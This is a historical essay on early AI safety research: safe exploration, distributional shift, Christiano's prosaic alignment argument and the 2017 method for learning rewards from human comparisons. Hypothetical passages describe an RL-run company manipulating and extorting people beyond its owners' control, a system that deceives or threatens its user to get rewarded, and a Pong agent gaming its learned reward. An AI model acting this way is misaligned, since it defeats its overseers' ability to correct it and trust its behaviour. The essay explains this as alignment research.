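A learning agent has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. An agent that experiments badly in a video game loses some points, but a robot helicopter may crash and be unable to learn anything more. DeepMind's Atari player explored by making some of its moves at random, which does nothing to avoid disaster.

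Engineers often handle the dangers of exploration by hard-coding a rule, such as one that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when the designers can list everything that might go wrong, which Amodei and colleagues thought unlikely for a system that runs a power grid. They thought safe exploration was probably the most studied of the five problems, so they mainly described existing ideas.

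One idea is to have the agent maximise its reward in the worst case, because an agent that maximises its average reward may accept a small risk of catastrophe. An agent can also begin with human demonstrations and stray only a little from them, or do its most dangerous learning in a simulator. Another option is to let it explore freely wherever mistakes are recoverable. A drone high above the ground, for example, has time to recover from a bad manoeuvre. With a reliable backup policy and a model of the surroundings, the drone can even dive, as long as the backup policy could still pull it out.

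Asking a person to approve risky actions raises the problem of oversight again, since the actions may be too many or too fast for anyone to judge. The agent would also have to recognise which actions are risky and find something safe to do while it waits.

Amodei and colleagues wanted a set of toy environments for experiments, with many kinds of traps that followed enough of a pattern for a careful agent to foresee them. They eventually aimed to find a single agent design that could learn to avoid the catastrophes in every environment.

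### Distributional shift

A robot trained to clean factory floors may use chemicals too harsh for an office. If its training included no pets, it may try to wash one with soap. Amodei gave the real example of a Google photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. He told Wiblin that most of the people in its training photos were white, and that the network did not flag the unfamiliar input.

Amodei and colleagues described the problem with two probability distributions, *p*₀ for the training examples and *p*\* for those the system meets in use. The system should often perform well on *p*\*, and it should detect when it is performing badly. One standard method assumes that the relation between an input *x* and the correct answer *y* stays the same, so that

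$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$$

and only the mix of inputs changes. The researcher can then give each training example the weight *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), which makes examples typical of the new setting count for more. If the two settings are far apart, a few examples receive enormous weights and the results become unreliable. Nor can the researcher test the assumption without correct answers from the new setting, so the method may fail silently, which is the very thing the designer hoped to prevent.

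A less ambitious method is to estimate only how often the system is wrong, using new examples without their correct answers. This could work even in completely unfamiliar conditions, because the system would need only to report a high error rate. It could then ask a person, fall back on a cautious policy or gather more information, such as by moving closer to someone it cannot hear. Training on many different datasets may also help, as one of the six researchers had found with speech recognition.

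The proposed demonstration was a speech system that learns from a standard set of recordings and then accurately estimates its own reliability on noisy or accented speech, even if it transcribes that speech poorly. Systems at the time performed badly on such speech and were usually overconfident.

### The objection from real accidents

Amodei told Conn's listeners that the reception had been more positive than he expected. Even Etzioni, who rejected the fears about superintelligence, had told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) had presented the five problems as minor at the time but likely to matter for future systems, which gave sceptics little to oppose. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy called the work the sort of research the grant-maker would be most excited to fund, but disclosed that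 four of the six researchers were its friends and technical advisers.

A deeper criticism came from the AI Now Institute at New York University. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with failures of systems already in use. They concluded that accidents arise as much from the institutions that build and deploy a system as from its algorithms.

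One of their cases is the death of a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car controlled by an automated driving system struck her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, its braking system could not prevent one. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator, distracted by a phone, looked back at the road about one second before the impact.

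Raji and Dobbe treated this as a case of safe exploration, because Uber was using public roads to gather data and develop its system. A human operator was supervising the car, and managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. In Raji and Dobbe's view, the safety measures existed and people failed to use them. They slightly overstated the official finding when they gave Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed these to the safety culture. Raji and Dobbe's argument still mostly holds, because none of these causes is a fault in a learning algorithm.

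Raji and Dobbe also objected to judging safety by what the designer intended. Sometimes a company knows about a harm and accepts it because other people suffer it. They cited a lawsuit in which subscribers complained that the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, had exposed their private records. This could happen without any algorithm behaving unexpectedly. Raji and Dobbe wanted safety researchers to study engineering practice and real cases, and to give affected people a say in what counts as safe.

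Amodei and colleagues could reply that they had limited their subject to accidents and had supported work on privacy, fairness and policy. They had also written that good methods for avoiding side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about each system in use. The Tempe crash did involve a technical failure. In their section on distributional shift, they had called for systems that detect their own uncertainty and respond cautiously, and a system that slowed down whenever it could not identify something in its path might have saved the woman's life. Better supervision might also have been enough, since the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

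This reply is reasonable about the crash, but Uber's decision to do without a technical safeguard already in the car favours Raji and Dobbe. The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had deactivated both without fully replacing what they did, and made them available again only after the crash. The reply also does not address the Netflix case, because a definition based on the designer's intentions excludes harms that the designer knowingly accepts.

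Two of the six researchers, Schulman and Steinhardt, later co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a broader research agenda that includes "systemic safety", which means reducing hazards in how people deploy machine learning.

### What safety researchers went on to study

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the literature that followed. They started with 2,783 candidate papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and kept 383. The number of publications grew from 2016 onwards, which they attributed partly to the spread of deep learning. *Concrete Problems* was among the 11 influential papers they used to find further work, so its prominence in their sample is partly a result of their method.

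The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behaviour", a category that includes work on self-modifying agents and the few papers that directly discuss AI as a threat to human existence. Researchers most often proposed an algorithm and tested it. About a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs. Much of this work resembles the experimental field Amodei wanted, but the tested algorithms often lacked the guarantees he had also hoped for.

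Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh agreed with him that the division between near-term and long-term safety is too simple, because the same technical problems and vocabulary appear on both sides. But their sample probably understates the work on AGI, because it leaves out most preprints and the online forums where some of the researchers most concerned with AGI discuss their ideas, and because the search ended in November 2023.

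They also partly agreed with Raji and Dobbe, and called for more research on how to bring social, ethical and political considerations into technical safety work. They found relatively little real-world testing of robots and other physical systems, although such tests can reveal dangers that simulations miss.

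## Christiano's position that alignment should be solved for machine learning as it exists

Christiano argued for prosaic alignment in his essay *Prosaic AI alignment*, posted on 19 November 2016. He thought the chance that developers would build AGI with roughly existing techniques was more than 10 percent. He did not claim this was the most likely outcome, but thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

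### The argument of the essay

Christiano called an AGI "prosaic" if it could replicate human behaviour and its builders did not have to discover anything fundamentally new about intelligence. The word describes only the techniques used, so a prosaic AGI could be far more capable than people. Christiano expected its builders to train it by reinforcement learning, because he thought other known methods would need new ideas to exceed human performance.

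Christiano saw no convincing argument that such a system was impossible. Over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against approaches that required researchers to understand how thinking works. He added that a forecaster in 1990 who had to describe a concrete way AGI might work could easily have given the same family of methods a 10 to 20 percent chance. Because that figure is a guess in hindsight about a hypothetical forecast, the record of learning algorithms is the stronger evidence.

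Christiano illustrated the risk by imagining shareholders who use RL to run an automated company that maximises its profit. While the company is weak, it makes and sells things cheaply, the law restrains it, and the shareholders keep the proceeds because they control its hardware and reward. A much stronger company might also influence government policy, or manipulate and extort people, and neither its owners nor the police could stop it. RL can maximise the profit recorded in the accounts, but that is not all the shareholders want.

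Christiano argued that if AGI is prosaic, researchers may already know what it looks like. This was his reply to the common view that they can deal with alignment once they see AGI. Building it would show them which method works and give them experimental data, which might make alignment research several times more efficient, but he didn't think the lack of these details was holding the research up. In 2016 a programmer could already write code that might learn to outperform people, given enough computing power and adjustment, but nobody could write code for any of the leading alignment proposals or say which experiments to run first. If AGI had arrived the next day, people would have had to live with it until a research project of unknown length was finished. Christiano thought this would probably turn out all right, but that the chance of disaster was far too high.

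He also put a limit on what waiting could gain. Suppose AGI might take one of several forms, each of which needs its own approach to alignment, and the likeliest form has probability *p*. A researcher who works on that form now has a probability *p* of having worked on the right one. Knowing the answer beforehand would therefore multiply the expected value of the researcher's effort by at most

$$\frac{1}{p}$$

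If the likeliest form of AGI has a probability of one in four, not knowing which form is right makes the work at most four times less valuable on average, a modest loss in exchange for starting years earlier. An unlucky researcher could still get nothing. The calculation also assumes that the right form is among those people can list. That is true of prosaic AGI by definition, so the calculation gives no reason for someone to change their mind if they expect AGI to depend on an idea nobody has had yet.

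Christiano argued that researchers who think prosaic AGI is improbable could still have good reason to work on aligning it. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as important if AGI arrives within 15 years as it is if AGI arrives later, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. At that ratio, a 10% chance of early AGI matters slightly more than a 90% chance of late AGI, and he thought early AGI was much more likely to be prosaic. The factor of ten is a rough guess, however, and the argument is much weaker if the true figure is two or three.

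Christiano also did not think the problem's difficulty was a reason to avoid it. If alignment is easy, he argued, researchers should soon have a candidate solution and can move on. Some people at MIRI thought aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that showing this would require ruling out every possible solution, and that no existing argument came close. If it was infeasible, he wanted strong evidence early, because preventing catastrophe would then depend on coordination among AI developers, who would need a convincing reason to change course.

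### Why an aligned system has to compete

In *Scalable AI control*, a blog post of December 2015, Christiano had proposed that a solution should minimise the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can pursue other goals. "AI control" was his term at the time for what is now usually called alignment.

Christiano (2017), in slides also titled *Scalable AI control*, turned this into a comparison. His benchmark was whatever AI system developers can build from the available ingredients without worrying about alignment. He proposed that researchers look for a version of that system that is aligned, is nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and remains so as the ingredients improve. They would face a different problem for each kind of AI.

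Christiano wanted alignment to be efficient because he worried about competition. In the essay, he imagined everyone agreeing to use only AI systems weak enough for people to control. Anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and if the unrestricted systems were powerful enough, a few defectors could overtake everyone else. He compared this to nuclear weapons. If the aligned system were as good as the unaligned one, hardly anyone would have a reason to defect.

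Christiano (2016), in *Handling destructive technology*, posted five days before the essay, granted that solving AI control would only delay the need for global coordination, but still thought it very valuable. According to the slides, the difficulty of the remaining political problem depends on how close the aligned version comes to the benchmark. In the 2015 post, he would accept a method that made future systems 1 percent harder to deploy, but not one that relied on insights nobody had yet or on extra work that was large compared with all of AI research.

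Two examples in that post show why Christiano cared about what happens as systems improve. In the first, a user presses a button to reward an RL system whenever it completes a task well. This would work with a weak system. But a system that plans parties better than its user will learn to produce plans that look good to the user, which may not be plans for good parties. It may also learn to get the button pressed by deceiving or threatening the user. In the second example, a car learns to drive by copying a human expert. This remains fairly safe, but however good the learning becomes, the car will also copy the human's split-second delay in reacting to brake lights, so it won't be competitive with cars that learn to drive in their own way. Christiano wanted a method that avoided both failures.

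This requirement is demanding. A laboratory that trusted its rivals, or a government able to enforce limits, could settle for a slower or narrower system. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's likely course, reported in its 2019 interview *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that MIRI was more willing than Christiano to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities. His stricter requirement makes most sense if coordination is likely to be poor. It also spread beyond OpenAI. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind research agenda, asked for solutions that were scalable and economical.

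### Where the idea arose

The idea came from Christiano's writing, not from OpenAI's safety team. He posted the essay about two months before OpenAI announced that he had moved from intern to full-time employee, and he still listed Berkeley as his affiliation on his slides from January 2017.

The main parts of the argument are older than the essay, and at least one is older than OpenAI. Christiano posted *Scalable AI control* on 5 December 2015, six days before OpenAI was announced. In it he cited his earlier post *The steering problem*, which asked whether someone with access to human-level cognitive abilities could write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities. That question is an early form of the demand for competitiveness. In *Research directions in AI control*, he said he wanted to focus on existing AI techniques and speculate as little as possible about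 future ones. The Future of Life Institute funded that work, and in an index of his posts, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, Christiano credited the institute with supporting the whole blog.

Other researchers were using these ideas before the essay appeared. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), MIRI's second research agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues cited the 2015 post for the point that methods that cannot keep up as AI becomes more intelligent will leave a large gap between what AI can do safely and what it can do efficiently. They also said that conversations with Christiano had inspired some of their topics.

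The word "prosaic" was new in November 2016, as was the explicit case for giving this kind of AGI priority. The essay's title may have changed, since Christiano listed it as "Prosaic AI control" in a roundup called *my recent posts*. He was evidently reconsidering his vocabulary at the time, because on the day the essay came out he also distinguished the three terms in *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (Christiano, 2016).

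The team's contribution was to build and test alignment methods. Christiano's blog had called for practical experience with such methods but consisted mostly of proposals. Using human feedback efficiently was one of the four research directions he had found most promising, and at OpenAI he could try this with colleagues on working RL systems. The preferences paper came out in 2017. The team's candidate solutions, iterated amplification and debate, followed in 2018, although he had already outlined amplification in his January 2017 slides.

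### How Christiano's reasons differed from Amodei's

Amodei and Christiano both wanted to work on the machine learning systems of the time, and hoped that this would connect safety research with the people building AI. They also distrusted research that depended on a detailed picture of the distant future. Christiano complained that researchers who accepted MIRI's long-term picture and those who rejected it had no agreed way to settle their disagreement, and that even spectacular success on MIRI's agenda would not settle it.

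Amodei and Christiano chose problems for different reasons. Amodei looked for problems where he could soon find out by experiment if he was wrong. Christiano started with a method and asked whether it would still work if the system became extremely good at maximising its reward, up to the limit of always choosing the highest-scoring output. He admired this way of testing ideas, which he considered characteristic of MIRI.

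Christiano's pessimism was deliberate and did not reflect what he expected to happen. For the sake of the exercise, he assumed that RL would remain the dominant method and that nobody would get better at designing rewards. He thought the second assumption was implausible. In 2015 he guessed that people would learn to build AI that did what they wanted by the time they could build AI that did anything much, even if nobody worked on control separately. He compared himself to an engineer designing safety features for a future car, who would make no progress by assuming that the finished car will have every reasonable precaution, because the engineer's job is to invent those precautions.

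Experiments played a smaller part in this approach. A test on a present-day system can show that a method is impractical, but not directly that it will work on a much stronger system. In the blog post *A possible stance for AI control research*, Christiano wrote that judging whether a method scales takes some theory, and that working implementations make the theory easier. In 2019, he told AI Impacts there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving AI safety on paper in advance. He reasoned that cleanly stated problems about algorithms are usually either impossible or solvable with a moderate amount of work. He admitted that messier problems can take a lot of effort, and alignment may well be one of them.

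Christiano had considered something close to Amodei's approach before *Concrete Problems* appeared. In the 2015 post he discussed building small test environments in which control was already difficult. He liked that such problems were certain to be real, whatever happened in the future. But he worried that they covered a narrow range of situations, that little was at stake in them, and that researchers could often patch the failures one by one. He still considered this work reasonable and a useful complement to his own. Six months later he co-authored *Concrete Problems*, which included many problems of this kind.

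If a new training method had stopped the boat in *CoastRunners* from circling the lagoon, Amodei would presumably have tested whether it worked on a harder game, and Christiano would presumably have asked whether it could still work once the agent understood the race better than the person judging it. Both questions needed asking, and a team of two could use the same experiments to study both.

That overlap helps explain why "prosaic" later came to cover both positions. Strictly, the word describes a kind of AGI and not a research method, so a theorist who never trains a network can work on prosaic alignment. But researchers who expect AGI to come from existing techniques have good reason to try their ideas on existing systems. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* starts from Christiano's definition, then describes the research as often relatively concrete and empirical, with examples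 including preference learning, debate and amplification. That description makes it easy to extend the word to any experimental safety work on current models, including work done for reasons closer to Amodei's.

### Objections to the premises

One objection is that if AGI is decades away, a larger and better-informed community will redo today's research with better tools, making the current work obsolete. Christiano largely agreed, and argued in *A possible stance* that this is a reason to concentrate on the possibility that AGI comes soon, since present work matters most in that case.

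Defenders of long-term theory replied that some discoveries have to come in order and that extra people cannot speed them up much. They argued, for example, that nobody could make progress on the foundations of AI control without first having probability theory and logic, and that some equally basic theory might still be missing. Christiano answered that even if this were completely true, it would only cancel the advantage of having more researchers later. Later researchers would still have more time and know more about AI. This is a good answer to the general claim that theory should come first, but it is weaker if AGI arrives soon and the missing theory turns out to be indispensable. Christiano knew that some people held that view and was highly sceptical of it.

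Another objection is that AGI will need new ideas, so alignment work on current techniques will not apply to it. Critics pointed to expert systems, programs that follow rules taken from human specialists and that once looked like a promising route to AI. Someone who had followed Christiano's advice then would have studied how to control expert systems, and the results would be of little use now. Christiano said the example made him more confident in his position. He thought that even a 10 percent chance of expert systems far surpassing people would have justified the work, and that this estimate would have seemed low at the time. He also doubted that a ten-year head start on abstract foundations would have helped much more. But he offered these views as intuitions and admitted he did not know what the core of the disagreement was.

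Christiano gave a better answer in the essay, where he argued that whatever kind of AGI people build will probably share techniques, and therefore problems, with a prosaic one. By 2016 this was not a fringe view even at MIRI, where the talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* that year called it plausible that AGI would have many qualities in common with the machine learning of the time. Christiano reasoned similarly about his own proposals, telling AI Impacts that even if iterated amplification was not the solution, its subproblems were likely to overlap with ones that would matter later.

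In 2026 the premise that AGI may need no new insight into intelligence looks much stronger than Christiano's 10 percent estimate suggested. The most capable systems are still neural networks trained with large amounts of data and computing power, and they now do much of the work in programming and some in research mathematics. People still disagree about whether fixing the remaining shortcomings will take a new idea. Christiano was less accurate about how developers would get this far. He expected them to rely mainly on RL, but current systems acquire much of their ability by learning to predict human writing before they are trained with RL. He also saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years if prosaic AGI was possible at all, and the 10-year mark was November 2026.

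## Learning goals from human comparisons

The safety team's collaboration with DeepMind first produced a way to train an RL agent towards a goal that nobody had written down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour. The researchers fitted a neural network, the reward model, to predict which clip a person would prefer, and trained the agent to maximise the model's predicted reward. Developers later used this method, RLHF, to train language models.

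The main obstacle was the amount of human evaluation required, since an agent may need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game and nobody can score all of it. Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He considered using an algorithm to simulate the human judge, which would have shown that a practical amount of feedback was enough. Amodei, his manager, convinced him that an experiment with real people would be more compelling.

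A reward model reduces the amount of human judgement needed because it learns from a small sample of judgements and then scores everything else the agent does. The researchers also wanted the method to work for tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as moving a robot whose body is very different from a human's.

### Three processes running at once

The system consists of three processes:

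1. The policy acts in its environment, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons collected so far.

The three processes run simultaneously. Clips pass from the first process to the second, comparisons from the second to the third, and the updated reward model from the third back to the first. The reward function therefore keeps changing as the agent trains, so Christiano and colleagues chose RL algorithms that adjust the policy directly, since these had worked with changing rewards before. They used A2C for Atari games and TRPO for simulated robots, mostly with standard settings. For TRPO they also tuned a bonus for varied actions, because the agent might otherwise stop exploring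 too early.

The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari games. The person could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program stored the two clips, σ¹ and σ², along with a pair of numbers, μ, that recorded the answer. A preference for the first clip gave μ = (1, 0), a preference for the second gave (0, 1), and a tie gave (½, ½). If the person could not tell, the program discarded the two clips.

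Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They got a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and for Atari they first had to play the game for five minutes. They were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. For example, they were not supposed to rate an agent lower for having fewer lives left.

### The mathematics of the reward model

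The reward model assigns a number to each step of a clip, based on what the agent observed and did. (For Atari it uses only the last four screen images.) Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the sums of these predicted rewards over the first and second clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a method published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Here, the difference between two clips' scores gives the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

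Training chooses the network's weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the predictions fit the recorded answers:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big( \mu_1 \log \hat{P} + \mu_2 \log (1 - \hat{P}) \big)$$

The sum runs over all stored comparisons, μ₁ and μ₂ are the two numbers in μ, and *P̂* is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip.

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 2.0 for the first clip and 1.0 for the second. The formula gives

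$$\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0} + e^{1.0}} = \frac{7.389}{7.389 + 2.718} = 0.731$$

or a 73.1 percent chance that the person prefers the first clip. If the person does, this comparison adds −log 0.731 = 0.313 to the loss. If the person prefers the second clip, it adds 1.313. Either way, training changes the weights so that the preferred clip would score higher and the other lower, and the change is larger when the answer was more surprising.

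People sometimes press the wrong key, however obvious the right answer is. The researchers therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, which changes the prediction to

$$\hat{P}_e = 0.9\,\hat{P} + 0.05$$

In the example, the probability falls to 70.8 percent, and the loss if the person prefers the first clip rises to 0.345. The allowance matters more when the two sums are far apart. If they differ by 10 and the person picks the lower-scoring clip, the original formula gives a loss of 10 and the adjusted one gives about 3, so a single mistaken choice can't distort the reward model as much.

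Adding the same amount to the reward for every step would not change any of these predictions, because both clips are equally long. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point. Before passing the predicted rewards to the RL algorithm, the researchers shifted them to an average of zero and rescaled them to a constant spread.

The researchers trained three reward models and averaged their normalised outputs. Each model learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. To limit overfitting, the researchers held back about 37 percent of the data from each model and adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on that data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The models were small neural networks. Those for robots had two layers of 64 units, and those for Atari had four convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images, followed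 by a layer of 64 units.

The program also used the three networks to choose its questions. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each network predict which clip the person would prefer, and sent the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the networks put the chance that the person prefers the first clip at 90, 50 and 10 percent, the answer should be more informative than if they all put it near 70 percent. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation, since it ignores how much the agent would gain from knowing the answer.

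For robots, a quarter of the comparisons used behaviour from an untrained policy moving at random. For Atari, the first 500 did, and the reward model trained on them before the agent began learning, so that the agent would not pick up bad habits from random rewards. The rate of comparisons then declined, halving after about 2 million time steps for robots and 5 million frames for Atari. The Atari reward model used only the latest 3,000 comparisons, which kept it up to date with the agent's behaviour.

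### Do people add up rewards?

The formula assumes that a person judges a clip by adding up how good each moment is. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a way to learn from comparisons without a reward model, describes a case where this fails. If one clip shows an agent approaching its goal and another shows it moving away, a person will prefer the first, even if the average distance from the goal is the same in both, because people also consider where the behaviour is heading, which the sum leaves out.

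*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed replacing the sum with regret, which is roughly how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best the agent could have done. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), regret fits a set of real human preferences better, but the sum remains attractive because it is simpler to use and much research builds on it. A problem with regret, as *SP3O* points out, is that the person may not know what the best behaviour would be.

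The 2017 instructions probably reduced the problem. Contractors judging a robot arm that had to reach a target were told to judge the whole clip rather than where the arm ended up, and that being near the target for a while and then far away was worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. This would have brought their answers closer to the formula than if they had judged as they liked.

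### The robots and the Atari games

To measure how well the method worked, Christiano and colleagues took tasks that already had a reward function and hid the reward from the agent. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also stopped telling the agent when a robot had fallen over or a game had ended, because those signals would have revealed part of the goal.

The researchers compared three ways of training: with human comparisons, with a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and with ordinary RL that had full access to the true reward. They aimed to do nearly as well as ordinary RL with far less information.

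The eight robotics tasks took place in a physics simulator and included hopping, walking, swimming and balancing a pendulum. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary RL on every task, although training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, it did slightly better than ordinary RL. The researchers thought the learned reward might be easier to learn from, since the reward model also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to high reward.

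Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, except that they did clearly better with a four-legged robot called Ant. The contractors had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which proved to be a useful hint. The original reward function also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

The seven Atari games were the ones that DeepMind's program had learned in 2013, and here the human judges made 5,500 comparisons per game. The results were more mixed:

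- In *BeamRider* and *Pong*, the agent matched or came close to ordinary RL with as few as 3,300 simulated comparisons.
- In *Seaquest* and *Qbert*, simulated comparisons eventually brought it near the level of ordinary RL, but more slowly. With human comparisons, the *Qbert* agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.
- In *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, it improved a good deal with simulated comparisons but never caught up.
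- In *Enduro*, a racing game, human comparisons beat ordinary RL.

*Enduro* gives points for overtaking, and an agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so A2C had almost nothing to learn from when trained on the game's score. The human judges rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which gave the agent useful feedback well before it could score. The agent trained on human feedback outperformed A2C trained on the score, but was only about as good as the Q-learning method behind DeepMind's original Atari player, also trained on the score.

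On most games, human comparisons worked as well as an equal number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as a set of simulated comparisons 40 percent smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggested that human comparisons did worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at uneven rates, which meant too many labels came from the same stage of training.

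Each result with human feedback came from a single run, whereas the other results were averages of three runs for Atari and five for robots. RL results can vary a lot from run to run, so the human result for any one game is weak evidence. The pattern across fifteen tasks is more convincing. For two of the robotics tasks, one of the researchers supplied the comparisons because time was short. Small trials of this kind are still common. In *LEMUR* (2026), which trains agents for people with conflicting preferences, the researchers acted as the human teachers and made 200 comparisons each.

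### The backflip

The method is most useful for tasks that have no reward function. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. They taught another robot to run on one leg with 800 comparisons. With about 1,300 comparisons, an *Enduro* agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it.

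According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflipping robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. At 1.5 seconds a clip, the person would have watched about 45 minutes of footage. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip by hand. It multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a combination of its height and other measurements. The function also worked, but they found the flip much less elegant.

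The backflip is in some ways weaker evidence than the benchmark tasks. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, and they could judge success only by watching because the task had no true reward. But anyone can see from the video whether the robot lands on its foot, and the comparison with the hand-written reward function shows why a person might choose this method even for a goal that a programmer could eventually write down.

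The labour was also cheap. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A day of computing cost about $25. Since the two costs were already similar, the researchers saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of comparisons further. The labour would cost far more if each comparison took an expert an hour, rather than taking an untrained person a few seconds.

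OpenAI later released the tools in *Gathering human feedback*, which includes a reward model that works with any agent, an example agent and a web page for collecting comparisons.

### What happened without each part

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered, using simulated comparisons so that they could repeat the runs.

The most revealing test was to gather all the comparisons at the start of training. In *Pong*, where each player tries to knock a ball past the other's paddle, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

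The cause was a form of distributional shift. Early in training the agent plays badly, so the comparisons cover only the situations that bad play produces. In *Pong* these presumably include many lost points and few won ones, so the reward model can learn that losing a point is bad without learning much about scoring. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explained that the reward model then has to extrapolate and may overestimate the reward. The agent seeks the highest predicted reward, so it is drawn to these overestimates. In this case the reward model rated keeping the ball in play above either winning or losing a point.

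If the comparisons continue during training, the person sees the rallies and can prefer a clip in which the agent scores. The reward model then lowers its estimate for rallies, and the agent has to find a better strategy. The three processes run together because the agent's behaviour changes as it trains, and a reward model that was accurate for its early behaviour may be wrong about what it does later.

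Other tests supported the use of clips and comparisons. In the robotics tasks, the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results with single frames. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues added that cutting clips below one or two seconds barely reduced the time a person took to judge them, since the person still had to work out what was happening.

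The researchers also tried fitting the reward model to the true total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons. Although a numerical score contains more information, comparisons worked much better for robots, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the scores were hard to predict. For Atari, neither was consistently better. The researchers had also found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

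Choosing pairs by disagreement was less successful, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. The reward model can be built without this step, and the next team to use the method left it out.

### What was new

The idea of learning from human preferences was several years old. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, wanted to train swarms of robots, for which an expert could neither write a reward function nor demonstrate the right behaviour. In their method, the agent demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the agent updates its model of the expert's preferences and tries again. They found that about two dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two test problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing doses in a simulated cancer treatment.

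In 2017, Christiano and colleagues said they followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues, but their work differed mainly in scale. Akrour and colleagues modelled preferences as a weighted sum of features of the agent's behaviour, which is adequate for a small problem but not when the agent sees only the pixels of a video game. Christiano and colleagues used a deep neural network instead. They also asked people to compare clips of a second or two rather than entire demonstrations, which let them collect roughly a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

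In 2012 another group had proposed learning from comparisons of short clips, but tested the idea only with simulated answers. A system called TAMER had learned a reward function from real people who rated the agent as they watched it, but the tasks were much simpler. In some other work the agent learned only while a person was giving feedback, which would be impractical for a game that takes thousands of hours to learn.

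The achievement was therefore to show that a known idea worked with the RL systems of the day at an affordable price, which some people had doubted. Christiano wrote in 2023 that these doubters had taken no interest in the deeper problems of learning from human judgement because they did not expect the basic method to be practical. He worked on the method partly to get people to study those problems.

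### Adding demonstrations

The two laboratories published a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), in November 2018. Four DeepMind researchers wrote it with Irving and Amodei of OpenAI. By Christiano's account, Irving had joined OpenAI in mid-2017, so he was probably the safety team's third member.

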